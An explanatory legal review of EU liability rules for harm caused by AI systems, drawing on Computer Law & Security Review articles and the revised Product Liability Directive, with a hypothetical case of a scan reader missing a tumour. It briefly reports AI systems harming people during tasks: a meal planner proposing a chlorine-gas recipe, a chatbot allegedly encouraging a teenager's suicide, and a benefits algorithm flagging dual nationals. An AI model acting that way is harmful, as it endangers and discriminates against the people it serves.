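# Computer Law &amp; Security Review on liability for harm caused by AI systems

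## The journal's liability articles and the law they assume

*Computer Law & Security Review* (CLSR) is a peer-reviewed journal of technology law published by Elsevier. Since 2015 it has published articles on who should pay when an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm. Steve Saxby, its founding editor, started it in 1985, when there was little computer law, as he recalled in Elsevier's *Editor in the Spotlight*. Henry Pearce is the current editor-in-chief, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Dr Henry Pearce*. The journal reports readers in more than 100 countries, including academics, practising lawyers, companies and government bodies. It asks contributors for new legal argument or policy ideas rather than description of the law, which helps explain why several of the liability articles propose reforms.

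The law in those articles is mainly European. National rules still govern most claims for damages in Europe, and the European Union (EU) has harmonised only parts of the field, chiefly liability for defective products under a 1985 directive.

### What a claimant has to prove

A person who suffers a loss normally bears it. Liability law sets out when a court may shift that loss to someone else. Botero Arcila explains in the 2023 draft of *AI Liability in Europe* that in most EU countries the victim has to show a harm or loss, fault by the person they are suing, and a causal link between the two. Common-law countries such as the United States and Canada usually count four elements, because they treat the duty to take care and the breach of that duty separately.

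Fault means a failure to take the care the law requires. A surgeon who follows accepted practice is not at fault if the patient dies, and so owes no compensation under fault-based liability. Strict liability does not require fault, so a defendant who took all reasonable care can still owe compensation. The claimant must still prove the damage and its cause and, in a product claim, a defect.

A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The test concerns the product, not its maker's conduct, although what the maker told buyers can affect the safety they are entitled to expect. In an American case, Justine Hsu's Tesla swerved into a curb in 2019 while its Autopilot driver-assistance feature was on, and the airbag fractured her jaw. In April 2023 a jury found that Autopilot had not failed to perform safely and awarded her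 nothing. One juror told reporters that Tesla's clear warnings that the car did not pilot itself had weighed heavily.

Causation usually depends on whether the damage would have happened even if the defendant had taken proper care or the product had not been defective. If it would have, the claim fails, however careless the defendant was or however defective the product.

The claimant normally carries the burden of proof on all these elements, so if the judge cannot tell whether a product was defective, the claimant loses. Legislators can ease this burden without removing any element by letting courts order the defendant to disclose evidence, or by creating a rebuttable presumption, which means the court treats a fact as proved unless the other side disproves it. For example, if a statute lets a court presume a defect once the claimant has proved that the product broke a mandatory safety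 rule, the manufacturer must then prove that the product was not defective or lose. Hacker, in *The European AI Liability Directives* (2023), found that the EU's 2022 proposals on AI liability relied mainly on these two devices.

### Opacity, complexity and autonomy

Claims over AI may still succeed under the ordinary rules, because people design the systems, choose the training data and act on the results, and a court can examine that conduct. Botero Arcila also points out that liability law already works in complicated industries such as energy and pharmaceuticals. On this account, the difficulty with AI comes from three properties that often occur together.

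Opacity means that the people who receive a system's output rarely know how the system reached it. Sometimes the cause is secrecy or the observer's lack of technical knowledge. A court can reduce secrecy by ordering a company to hand over its code and records, but it can do much less about opacity that comes from the mathematics. A machine-learning model may weigh tens of thousands of features in ways that don't match human reasoning, and even its developers may be unable to say why it classified one case as it did.

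Opacity makes fault or defect hard to prove. It also makes causation hard to prove, because the claimant has to connect a harmful output to something that somebody did wrong. It can also hide the damage. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning system to flag suspicious childcare benefit claims. The system tended to mark parents with dual nationality as high risk. The civil servants who reviewed those cases did not learn the reason for the score, and parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. The pattern began to emerge only around 2019. Until then, a parent could know that the authority wanted money back but not that there was unlawful discrimination to sue over.

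**Complexity** mainly makes it harder to prove causation and to identify whom to sue. Many parties contribute to one system: one company may collect the data, another train the model, a third adapt it and a fourth deploy it. The parts of the system also interact in ways that nobody can fully predict from the parts alone, and updates or new data may change the system after its sale.

Botero Arcila's example is the crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in Indonesia in 2018. Flight-control software acting on faulty sensor data forced the aircraft's nose down 26 times in ten minutes. Indonesian investigators held Boeing and the American aviation regulator primarily responsible, but also partly blamed the pilots, the maintenance crews and a component supplier. The software was conventional automation that did not learn, so the example shows that this kind of complexity predates AI. Such disputes can also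 end without a court determining the causes. In 2021 Boeing accepted sole liability for a second crash, in Ethiopia, and in exchange the victims' families gave up punitive damages and further disclosure of evidence.

**Autonomy** means that a system can perform a task without anyone having defined every step in advance, so it may produce outputs that no programmer intended. In 2023, a New Zealand supermarket's meal planner offered customers a recipe for chlorine gas when its inputs included household items other than food.

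This property mostly affects fault. A manufacturer is careless only if it neglects a danger that a careful manufacturer would have foreseen, and Buiten, de Streel and Peitz, in *The Law and Economics of AI Liability* (2023), note that errors in AI systems can be hard to foresee. They also note that a user's duty to monitor such a system is hard to define. Buiten and colleagues observe that autonomy also moves control from users to producers, so a rule directed first at the person operating the machine may target someone who could have done little to prevent the accident.

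### A missed tumour

A hypothetical medical case combines these difficulties. A hospital uses an AI system, bought from a manufacturer, to read chest scans. The system clears a scan that shows a tumour. The hospital relies on the result, and the patient's treatment starts a year late.

The patient can sue the hospital for fault and the manufacturer under the strict liability rules for defective products. The two claims require partly different evidence.

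| What the patient must prove | Against the hospital | Against the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | Injury from the delay, such as a tumour that has spread or a shorter life | The same injury |
| Fault or defect | The hospital failed to take the care the law requires, for example by using the system on a group of patients for whom it was unsuitable, or by skipping checks that good practice demands | The system did not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires |
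| Causation: the missed tumour | With proper care, the hospital would have found the tumour at the time of the scan | Without the defect, the system would have flagged the scan |
| Causation: the injury | Treatment a year earlier would have led to a better outcome | The same |

The problem in the last row has little to do with AI. Patients face it whenever a doctor diagnoses cancer late, and medical experts can give evidence on it. The patient had the tumour before anyone read the scan, so the claim covers only the harm caused by the year's delay.

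The cases in the middle rows are harder. A single missed tumour does not prove a defect, because every reader of scans, human or machine, misses some. The patient would want to know how often the system misses tumours of this kind, how it performs on similar patients, and what standard to compare it with. The manufacturer is likely to hold most of that information. The hospital can argue that it bought a well-tested product and used it as instructed. The manufacturer can also blame the hospital's scanner or settings, while the hospital can blame the software. The patient could lose both claims even if everyone agrees that the tumour was visible on the scan.

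The patient could also claim against the manufacturer for fault, for example for training the system on too few scans of early tumours. They would have to prove what happened during development, which is even harder for an outsider to reconstruct.

### The AI Act and the two liability proposals

The EU's AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024, applies before harm occurs, setting safety duties for AI systems to prevent it. Its stricter duties apply to high-risk systems. The European Student Think Tank's *Closing the Gap* (2025) describes this category as covering mainly eight areas, including employment, law enforcement, border control and access to essential services. Under the 2024 text, systems can also qualify as high-risk through product-safety law. This route includes medical devices that need an outside body's assessment before sale, which would normally include software that reads scans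 for tumours. Developers of high-risk systems must, among other things, design them so that a person can oversee them effectively in use.

None of this gives the patient a claim for damages. Hacker wrote that the draft Act contained no individual rights for people affected by AI systems. The final text adds a right to complain to a supervisory authority and, for certain decisions, a right to an explanation. Compensation remains a matter for liability law, where a breach of the Act's duties may help a claimant show fault or defect.

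The European Commission proposed two directives on compensation in September 2022. One became the revised Product Liability Directive (PLD), which keeps strict liability for manufacturers, expressly extends it to software, and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The other, the AI Liability Directive (AILD), would have made fault-based claims under national law easier to prove, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025.

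### How the journal's question changed

CLSR published at least ten articles on AI liability between 2015 and early 2025. The earliest begin with the legal status of AI systems. In *Liability for damages caused by artificial intelligence* (2015), Čerka, Grigienė and Sirbikytė asked who is responsible for damage caused by an AI system when no legal system treats AI as a subject of law. Their answer started from the idea that AI is a tool. They returned to the question of AI's legal status in *Is it possible to grant legal personality to artificial intelligence software systems?* (2017), which considered whether the law could give such a system the capacity to hold rights and duties, own assets and be sued. The topic had political backing at the time. The European Parliament passed a resolution on robotics that year which, according to Chambers' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability*, pointed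 to shortcomings in the ordinary liability rules where robots learn from their own experience.

The Commission's 2022 proposals shifted the discussion to claims against companies and people, and much of their text concerned evidence. The journal's 2023 articles follow the proposals closely. Buiten and colleagues asked which liability rules would keep the total cost of AI-related harm lowest, and compared the two proposals with those rules. In November, Hacker asked whether the proposals would compensate victims effectively and, if not, what should replace them. *The European Commission's approach to extra-contractual liability and AI*, by De Bruyne and colleagues, evaluated both proposals in the same volume.

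In 2024 the journal's liability articles addressed narrower questions. Montagnani, Najjar and Davola examined how the EU's approach to AI liability would work in financial services. Botero Arcila, in the version CLSR published that September, asked how well the liability proposals complement the AI Act and how they treat the person who is supposed to supervise the AI system. In *Generative AI in EU law*, Novelli and colleagues discussed liability for systems that produce text and images, alongside privacy, intellectual property and cybersecurity.

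Two articles in the first volume of 2025 go into more detail. In *The end of open source?* (2025), Colonna examines what the new PLD and the EU's cybersecurity rules for digital products mean for open-source software. In *My AI, my code, my secret* (2025), Grozdanovski asks whether a claimant could participate meaningfully in a trial under the AILD proposal if the defendant's trade secrets stood in the way. Herbosch's *To err is human* (2025), in the same volume, concerns the risks of AI systems that make contracts.

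The two articles by Čerka and colleagues would be of limited use to the patient with the missed tumour, who can already sue a hospital and a manufacturer and doesn't need a third defendant without assets. Grozdanovski's question is much closer to the patient's problem, which is getting the manufacturer's records and understanding them. But the later articles have also dated, because most of those from 2023 and 2024 analyse two Commission drafts, one of which changed before it became law, while the other never became law.

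## Defective AI products: the revised Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so the patient with the missed tumour can use the PLD only if the hospital's scan reader meets that condition. If the hospital acquired the system in 2025, the 1985 directive governs the claim, even if the system misses the tumour in 2028. The new directive's original text had "after 9 December", while the 1985 directive covers only products from before 9 December, so neither directive would have covered a product first sold on that day. The EU corrected the mistake in May 2026.

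A large update can change that. Recital 40, part of the explanatory text before the articles of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), treats a substantially modified product as newly supplied on the day of the change, even if the change came from an AI system's own continuous learning. Where safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes the hazard or increases the risk. An upgrade that let the scan reader examine a different organ might qualify, but a routine bug fix would not.

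### National law in December 2026

A directive binds member states, so the patient sues under the national law that implements it. They have until 9 December 2026 to pass that law, and with few exceptions they may not make it stricter or more lenient than the directive.

Germany transposed the directive late, but apparently before the deadline. A&O Shearman's *Germany* (2026) reported a first reading in the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, on 4 March. According to the Bundestag's records, the government's bill replaces the Product Liability Act of 1989 with a new statute. Hausding's *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) announced the final vote for 8 October, and a press release that week, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), confirmed that the bill had passed. Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), published on a German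 technology site on 1 December, reported that the new rules would cover apps, software and AI from 9 December.

Austria will probably miss the deadline. Its consultation on a draft ended on 12 November, and *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that parliament still had no government bill on 4 December. If Austria is late, an Austrian patient generally could not invoke the directive against a private manufacturer. The court would interpret the existing statute in line with the PLD as far as the wording allows. Where it does not, the patient might have to seek compensation from the state for its delay.

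### Software, claimants and damage

Article 4 lists software as a product, and recital 13 includes AI systems however the manufacturer supplies them. The scan reader is therefore a product whether the hospital runs it on its own computers or sends its scans to the manufacturer's server. The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) discusses an almost identical case, in which a hospital's AI system classifies a patient's tissue as free of cancer, treatment comes late and the patient dies. The institute, an independent body that drafts proposals for European law, treats the system as a product in the claim against its developer. However, the hospital provides a service when it interprets the output, and the PLD does not cover services.

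Only natural persons can suffer compensable damage under the PLD, although heirs or an insurer that has paid the victim may take over the claim. Article 6 recognises three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for professional purposes
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally

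Victims can also recover material losses that follow from such damage, including lost income. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. The revised directive removes the €500 of property damage that victims had to bear themselves under the old rules, as Januschewsky notes. The patient has a personal injury and so easily meets the damage requirement.

### What counts as a defect

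Under Article 7, the safety expectations that matter are those of the public at large, not of a particular patient or hospital. The court must weigh all the circumstances, including the nine that the article lists.

One circumstance in deciding whether a product is defective is the effect of its ability to learn after sale. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour causes harm. The European Law Institute, citing Hacker's CLSR article, concludes that a hazardous capacity to learn can itself be the defect. Another circumstance is the date by which a court judges the product. This is normally the day of sale, but if the manufacturer keeps control of the product because it can still supply updates, it is the day that control ends. If the manufacturer sold the scan reader in 2027 and could still update it in 2029,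 it cannot simply defend the system by the standards of 2027.

A third circumstance is particularly important for the patient. Where a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, the court must consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. Without this rule, the manufacturer of a scan reader that overlooks a tumour could argue that the product merely failed to help, because defect concerns safety rather than usefulness and the scan reader did not physically injure anyone. The legislators give a smoke alarm as an example. A scan reader meant to detect cancer looks similar, although the manufacturer may answer that it sells an aid to doctors, who make the diagnosis themselves.

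The claim is most likely to fail on the question of how many errors make the system defective. The European Law Institute points out that a court can judge software by its behaviour, without searching the code for a mistake. It also regards software errors as largely unavoidable, and leaves national courts to decide whether the public may expect a tissue-reading system to be free from the risk of error. If courts set that standard, almost every missed tumour would lead to compensation. Otherwise, they would need a benchmark for acceptable error, which the PLD does not supply.

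Suppose, with invented figures, that the scan reader misses 8% of early tumours and experienced radiologists miss 10%. The system looks safe on average, but suppose it misses 30% of tumours in patients with scarred lungs, while radiologists still miss 10%. A patient with scarred lungs then has a strong argument that the system is defective, provided the court looks at that group rather than the average. Article 7 slightly supports this approach because it requires the court to consider the specific needs of the group for whom the manufacturer intended the product, but it does not specify how finely the court should divide the patients.

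The scan reader is not defective merely because a better product or a later update exists, so the patient cannot win just by showing that next year's version finds the tumour. Whether courts may weigh a product's risks against its benefits, or against the cost of making it safer, is disputed, and the Court of Justice of the EU has yet to rule on it. If they may, liability will depend more on whether the manufacturer made reasonable design choices. Hacker argues that liability under the PLD is not truly strict either way.

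The manufacturer might try to avoid the problem by printing the error rates in the manual. A court will take the instructions into account, but under recital 31 a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. A clear instruction not to use the system on scarred lungs would be more effective, because it is relevant to which uses were reasonably foreseeable. If the hospital ignored that instruction, the patient may have a stronger claim against the hospital than against the manufacturer.

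Recital 30 allows a court to find a product defective without examining it individually if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. Copies of a software version are normally identical, so once one patient has proven a version defective, later patients could find it much easier to prove the same defect.

### Defendants and evidence

Under Article 8, the manufacturer is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component that the manufacturer built into the product or allowed others to add. If another company trained the model inside the scan reader, the patient can sue both companies, and either may have to pay the full amount. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If neither exists, the patient can sue the company that handles storage and dispatch. A distributor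 is liable only if none of these parties can be identified in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the patient's request.

The hospital would also become a manufacturer if it substantially modified the system by retraining it on the hospital's own scans, outside the original manufacturer's control, and then put the modified system into service. Ordinary use would not make the hospital a manufacturer.

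Once the patient has sued, Article 9 lets them ask the court to order the defendant to disclose evidence. They must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The scan, the later diagnosis and a radiologist's opinion that the tumour was visible could be enough. They could then request test results for similar patients, reports of earlier misses and a record of which software version was used on the scan. The court may order disclosure only of what is necessary and proportionate, and it must protect trade secrets, for instance by limiting who can read a document.

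The manufacturer may have to compile new documents from existing evidence, and the court can require it to present technical material in an understandable form. Recital 42 refers to compiling and classifying available evidence, so it is less clear that a court could order a new test, such as running the patient's scan through a corrected version of the product. The PLD leaves disclosure before the lawsuit and disclosure by third parties to national law. A patient who sues only the manufacturer may therefore need national rules to obtain the hospital's logs.

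### The presumptions

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the patient but contains five rebuttable presumptions that can replace part of the proof.

| What the court presumes | Conditions | The missed tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Defect, Article 10(2)(a) | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | Available if the manufacturer withholds its test results |
| Defect, Article 10(2)(b) | The product breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the risk of the damage suffered | Available if the system breaches, for example, a relevant rule on medical devices |
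| Defect, Article 10(2)(c) | An obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | Doubtful for one missed tumour; stronger if the system reported healthy lungs on a blank image |
| Causation, Article 10(3) | The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect | Available once the patient establishes that the system misses too many such tumours |
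| Defect, causation or both, Article 10(4) | Despite disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulties of proof, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that the defect or causal link is likely | Available if the records do not explain the error but point towards a defect |

The last presumption deals most directly with opacity. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of complexity. The patient need not explain how the system works or why its features make proof hard. They must argue, but need not prove, that the difficulties are excessive. They must also show that a defect is likely, which is a lower standard than the high probability that national courts often demand.

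A presumption fills a gap in the facts, but it does not set the benchmark for judging the system. If the manufacturer discloses every error rate, the court may know exactly how often the system misses tumours but not whether that is too often. Someone has to settle the standard before anyone can say that a breach of it is "likely".

The benchmark also affects causation. Suppose the court accepts a 10% miss rate for patients with scarred lungs and finds the system defective because it misses 30%. Out of 100 tumours, the system misses 30, and an acceptable system would have missed perhaps ten of those. The chance that the defect caused this patient's miss is then about two in three. If the system had missed 15%, the chance would be only one in three. Both figures assume that the acceptable system would miss only tumours that the defective one also misses. The presumption of causation in Article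 10(3) would help the patient in both cases, but in the second the manufacturer could try to rebut it with its own statistics.

The patient must then show that the late diagnosis led to a worse outcome. National law sets the test for causation, and the European Law Institute notes that causation can be difficult to prove when software only prompts a human decision. The manufacturer may argue that the hospital's radiologist should have caught the tumour. But if the defect contributed to the damage, Article 13 bars the court from reducing the manufacturer's liability on the ground that a third party, here the hospital, was also at fault.

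### The delay of the AI Act's high-risk duties

The usefulness of the presumption based on a breach of safety rules depends on which rules are in force. The AI Act would have supplied many of them, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as employment, and on 2 August 2028 for systems that qualify as high-risk through product-safety law, as medical software normally does.

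For the scan reader, the PLD therefore applies for almost 20 months before the patient can rely on any high-risk duty under the AI Act. The gap can last much longer for a particular product, because a manufacturer that lawfully sells one unit of a model before August 2028 can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

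The patient can still rely on the EU's medical-device rules, which already require devices to be safe and to perform as intended. A breach of those rules can trigger the presumption. The AI Act's more specific rules cover the quality of training data and automatic logging, and would suit a claim that the manufacturer trained the system on too few scans of scarred lungs. Recital 46 expressly extends the presumption to products without legally required logging. Until the AI Act's logging duty applies, a missing log triggers the presumption only if some other law requires the log. A court might still treat the postponed duties as a guide to what the public can expect, but the patient would then have to argue that the device was defective without relying on the presumption.

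### Defences

Under Article 11, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect probably arose after it placed the product on the market. This defence is weak for software because it does not apply where the defect comes from software or updates within the manufacturer's control, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. The PLD does not oblige manufacturers to supply updates, but it can make them liable for the consequences of not doing so. If the manufacturer issued a correction and a hospital failed to install it, the manufacturer is not liable for the missing update under recital 51.

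The development-risk defence applies if the manufacturer proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the manufacturer's own engineers knew. For software that the manufacturer can update, the test appears to extend through the whole period of control, so research published after the sale can defeat the defence. A system's opacity should rarely be enough to establish the defence, because testing can reveal a defect even when nobody can explain it. For example, testing a system on enough scans of scarred lungs would reveal that it misses tumours in them. Member states may keep existing laws that exclude the defence, or exclude it for specific products in the public interest.

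The manufacturer cannot limit its liability to the patient by contract. The patient generally has three years to sue, starting when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and the responsible party. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product reached the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

### A chatbot that gives dangerous advice

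The final PLD excludes information and services, so a claim over a chatbot, one of the generative systems Novelli and colleagues discussed, must first address those two exclusions. In its *Krone* judgment of 2021, the Court of Justice refused to apply product liability to harmful advice printed in a newspaper. The European Law Institute would extend that reasoning only to content that an AI system displays unchanged. In its example, a platform shows a user's old recipe for a horseradish poultice, with a typing error that turns eight minutes into eight hours. The platform is not liable under the PLD for the burned skin, but it is liable as the manufacturer of a defective system if its AI system writes the faulty recipe itself.

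The institute distinguishes software from a service by asking who chose the tool, who decided when to run it, who entered the inputs and who checks the output first. With a chatbot, the answer is usually the customer, so the chatbot is a product. The supermarket meal planner that suggested a recipe for chlorine gas would probably also be a product under this test. This is the institute's tentative view, and the Court of Justice may decide differently.

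It would be fairly easy to argue that a chatbot is defective if it gives a user a recipe that produces poison gas. Causation is harder to establish when a chatbot encourages self-harm and the user acts on it, as the parents in the American case *Raine v. OpenAI* allege happened in their son's suicide. The PLD leaves it to national law to determine how the victim's own decision affects causation. The PLD covers distress only if it amounts to medically recognised harm, so a user who merely became anxious has no claim under it.

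### A free model inside a commercial product

Free and open-source software, the subject of Colonna's article, falls outside the PLD if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If the scan-reader company builds an exempt open-source model into its product, recital 15 makes the company liable for defects in the model, but not the model's developers. The patient can still claim against the company, which is the main defendant. The company cannot recover what it pays from the developers under the PLD, so it has a strong reason to test the models it downloads.

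The exemption is less certain for a large company that releases a model free of charge. Free supply can still be commercial, for example if the supplier takes personal data in return and uses it for more than improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that gives away a model to attract customers to its paid cloud service arguably has a business purpose. The recital also describes open-source software as software that users may freely run, study, modify and share. A model may not meet that description if its licence forbids some uses or its developer publishes the trained weights but not the code.

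### Lost investments and refused credit

*The EU Regulatory approach(es) to AI liability* (Montagnani, Najjar and Davola, 2024) opens with a dispute over an AI trading system. In 2017 the investment manager Tyndaris agreed to run an account for VWM Limited using K1, a system that predicted market sentiment from news and social media. VWM lost about $22 million. Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and VWM counterclaimed that Tyndaris had misrepresented what K1 could do. The parties settled before the English High Court ruled.

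The PLD would not have helped VWM, because VWM is a company and its loss was purely economic. A private investor using the same system would also have no claim, nor would a person wrongly rejected by a credit-scoring system, even if the system discriminated. Under recital 24, neither pure economic loss nor discrimination is enough on its own for a claim. These victims need to rely on contract, data-protection or anti-discrimination law, or bring a fault-based claim. Montagnani and colleagues analysed the PLD together with the now-withdrawn proposal for an AI Liability Directive, which was the more relevant of the two for most financial harm.

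### Harm before any sale

A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Putting into service means the first use in the EU, in the course of a commercial activity, of a product that has not previously been sold. If the scan reader injures a patient during a hospital trial, the outcome depends on whether the trial counts as such a use. The 2001 *Veedfald* judgment supports the patient's case. One public hospital had made a defective fluid for use in another under the same authority, and the Court of Justice held that the fluid had been put into circulation although nobody had sold it. The European Law Institute interprets the PLD's definition as preserving this result.

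The 2026 amendments make the question more pressing because they let developers of medical AI test high-risk systems in real-world conditions outside supervised regulatory sandboxes. Under the AI Act, authorised testing of this kind does not count as putting a system into service, but the developer remains liable for damage under the applicable EU and national liability law. A court applying the PLD would have to decide whether the trial meets the directive's separate definition of putting into service. Someone hurt in a closed laboratory test before any commercial use would almost certainly have to prove fault or rely on another national compensation rule.

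## Fault, causation and proof: the withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have made it easier to obtain evidence and to prove one part of causation in fault claims outside the PLD, such as the patient's claim against the hospital or a claim over wrongly refused credit. It would have covered any victim, including companies, and any damage that national law compensates, but only in non-contractual claims.

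The AILD would have left each country's definitions of fault, damage and causation in place, without creating a new right to compensation. The Commission chose rebuttable presumptions as the "least interventionist tool" because businesses had objected to a full reversal of the burden of proof. Five years after the deadline for national laws, the Commission would have reviewed whether operators of some systems should face strict liability and compulsory insurance.

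### Disclosure before and during a lawsuit

Under Article 3, a court could have ordered a manufacturer or operator to disclose evidence about a high-risk AI system suspected of causing damage. The patient could have requested such an order before suing anyone, but only after asking the hospital or manufacturer directly and being refused. They would also have had to give the court enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible. They could then have read the hospital's logs and the manufacturer's test results before deciding whom to sue. The PLD leaves disclosure before a lawsuit to national law.

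During a lawsuit against the hospital, the court could also have ordered the manufacturer to hand over evidence if the patient had made all proportionate attempts to get it from the hospital. If a defendant disobeyed an order, the court would have presumed the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. This sanction would have applied only to defendants, so if the patient sued the hospital alone and the manufacturer disobeyed, the court would not have presumed a breach by the hospital.

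*Anatomy of a Fall* (Cristina Frattone, Verfassungsblog, 2025) warns that the plausibility requirement could have overwhelmed claimants and made the right to disclosure less useful. The patient, who has a scan showing a tumour, could probably have met the requirement, but it would have been much harder for a job applicant who suspects discrimination and has seen only a rejection letter.

### The presumption of a causal link

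A fault claim over an AI system usually has to connect the defendant's fault to the system's output, and the output to the damage. Article 4 dealt only with the first link. A court had to presume that link if all of these conditions held:

1. The claimant had proved fault by the defendant or by someone for whom the defendant was responsible, or the court had presumed fault because the defendant disobeyed a disclosure order. The fault had to be a breach of a duty of care, under EU or national law, that was directly intended to protect against the damage in question.
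2. In the circumstances, it was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the system's output or its failure to produce one.
3. The claimant had proved that the output, or the failure to produce one, gave rise to the damage.

A manufacturer that failed to file documents with an authority would therefore not have faced the presumption in a claim for physical injury. Further rules depended on the defendant and the AI system.

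| Claim | Additional rule in Article 4 |
|---|---|
| Against the manufacturer of a high-risk system | The fault must be a breach of the AI Act's rules on training data, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, or prompt correction or recall |
| Against the operator of a high-risk system | The first condition is met if the operator did not use or monitor the system according to its instructions, did not suspend its use where appropriate, or gave it input data that was irrelevant to its purpose |
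| Over any high-risk system | No presumption if the defendant shows that the claimant can reasonably obtain enough evidence and expertise to prove the link |
| Over any other AI system | The presumption applies only if the court considers the link excessively difficult for the claimant to prove |
| Against a private person using the system non-professionally | The presumption applies only if that person materially interfered with the system's operating conditions, or had the duty and ability to set them but failed to do so |

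The list for operators was not exhaustive, since recital 26 also allowed claimants to rely on other duties of care. Any defendant could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage.

### If the system clears scans alone

Suppose the hospital sends patients home whenever the system clears their scans. The instructions require high-resolution images, but the hospital uses low-resolution ones to save time. The system misses the patient's tumour, and treatment starts a year late.

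The patient can prove fault, because the hospital ignored an instruction meant to protect patients. Under ordinary rules, the patient might then have to prove that the system would have flagged the tumour on a sharper image. No such image exists, and it may be impossible to work out the answer from the model. The AILD would have helped most here. The poor images are reasonably likely to have influenced the result, so the court would have presumed that they led to the miss.

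The hospital could have rebutted this with tests showing that the system misses such tumours just as often on sharp images. If the scanner had stored the full-resolution data, the hospital could also have argued that an expert could rerun the system, so the patient did not need the presumption.

The patient would still have had to prove that the missed tumour caused the injury. Missing it clearly delayed treatment, because no doctor looked at the scan, but the effect of the delay is less certain. Suppose, with invented figures, that treatment cures 60% of such patients if it starts on time and 40% if it starts a year late. Out of 100 patients who start late, 60 are not cured, and earlier treatment would have cured 20 of those. If this patient was not cured, there is therefore a one in three chance that the delay was the reason. This assumes that earlier treatment would also have cured everyone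 whom late treatment cures. A court that requires the patient to show that the delay probably prevented a cure would reject the claim, while a French court could compensate the patient for the lost chance. The AILD would not have changed either result.

If the hospital had followed the instructions and good medical practice, the AILD would not have helped the patient against it, because the presumption requires fault and the hospital would not have been at fault.

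### If a doctor decides after seeing the output

Suppose the system marks the same low-resolution scan as clear, and a radiologist looks at both the scan and the result before sending the patient home. Recital 15 appears to leave this case outside the AILD, because it excludes damage caused by a human assessment where the AI system only provided information or advice that the person took into account. The patient then could not have relied on the disclosure rules or the presumption.

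The Commission reasoned that such a case is no harder to prove than one without AI. This is convincing if the tumour was plain to see, because the patient can sue over the doctor's mistake, and another radiologist can examine the scan and testify that a competent colleague would have found the tumour.

The argument for the exclusion is less convincing if the tumour was faint and the radiologist reasonably trusted a system with a good record. The radiologist may then not have been at fault. The hospital was at fault earlier, when it supplied poor images, and the patient must show that this fault produced the wrong output, which in turn misled the radiologist. That link is still hard to prove because the system is opaque. The exclusion could also have affected many high-risk systems, because the AI Act requires them to be designed for effective human oversight, which is the subject of much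 of Botero Arcila's article.

In the Verfassungsblog article, Frattone suggests a way around recital 15. The Court of Justice held in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a human assessment would not count as the cause of the damage if the AI system's advice had substantially shaped it. The binding text of the AILD gives this argument some support, because Article 2 referred to damage caused by an output and did not mention advice to humans. However, the Court was interpreting data-protection law in *SCHUFA*, and recital 15 specifically addressed advisory systems.

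Even if a court accepted the argument, the patient would have to show how much the radiologist relied on the system. The best evidence might be a log of the radiologist spending four seconds on each scan and almost never disagreeing with the system's result. To get that log under Article 3, the patient would first have had to persuade the court that the AILD might apply.

### Hacker's case for a single regulation

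Hacker considered the two proposals a half-hearted step in the right direction. Hacker's first premise is that the contrast between a fault-based AILD and a strict PLD is fictional. The texts support this for claims against manufacturers. If the scan reader misses too many tumours in scarred lungs, a claimant under the PLD would argue that its performance makes it defective, while a claimant under the AILD would have argued that the manufacturer breached the AI Act's duties on accuracy or training data. Both claims would have needed much the same evidence about what the manufacturer should have achieved.

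The premise is weaker for operators. A hospital that only uses the system is not liable under the PLD, so an injured patient has no strict liability claim against it under that directive. The AILD could also have applied to discrimination and pure economic loss, which the PLD does not cover.

The second premise is that the two directives were poorly coordinated and that one fully harmonising regulation should replace them. A regulation applies directly, without national laws to implement it, and full harmonisation prevents countries from adopting stricter or looser rules. The AILD set only a minimum and left the claim itself to national law. Hacker's solution would make the rules more uniform, but it could also remove national rules that are better for victims, which the AILD expressly preserved. Frattone adds that harmonising liability at EU level interferes significantly with national law,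 and that EU countries have long struggled to agree in this field.

The third premise is that the AI Act's high-risk category is wrong for individual claims. Legislators designed it to decide which systems need supervision for society's sake, while a claimant is concerned with harm one system did to one person. Hacker finds that the category leaves out some risky uses and may too readily include general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT. The meal planner that suggested a recipe for chlorine gas would probably not be high-risk, so a poisoned customer could not have used Article 3.

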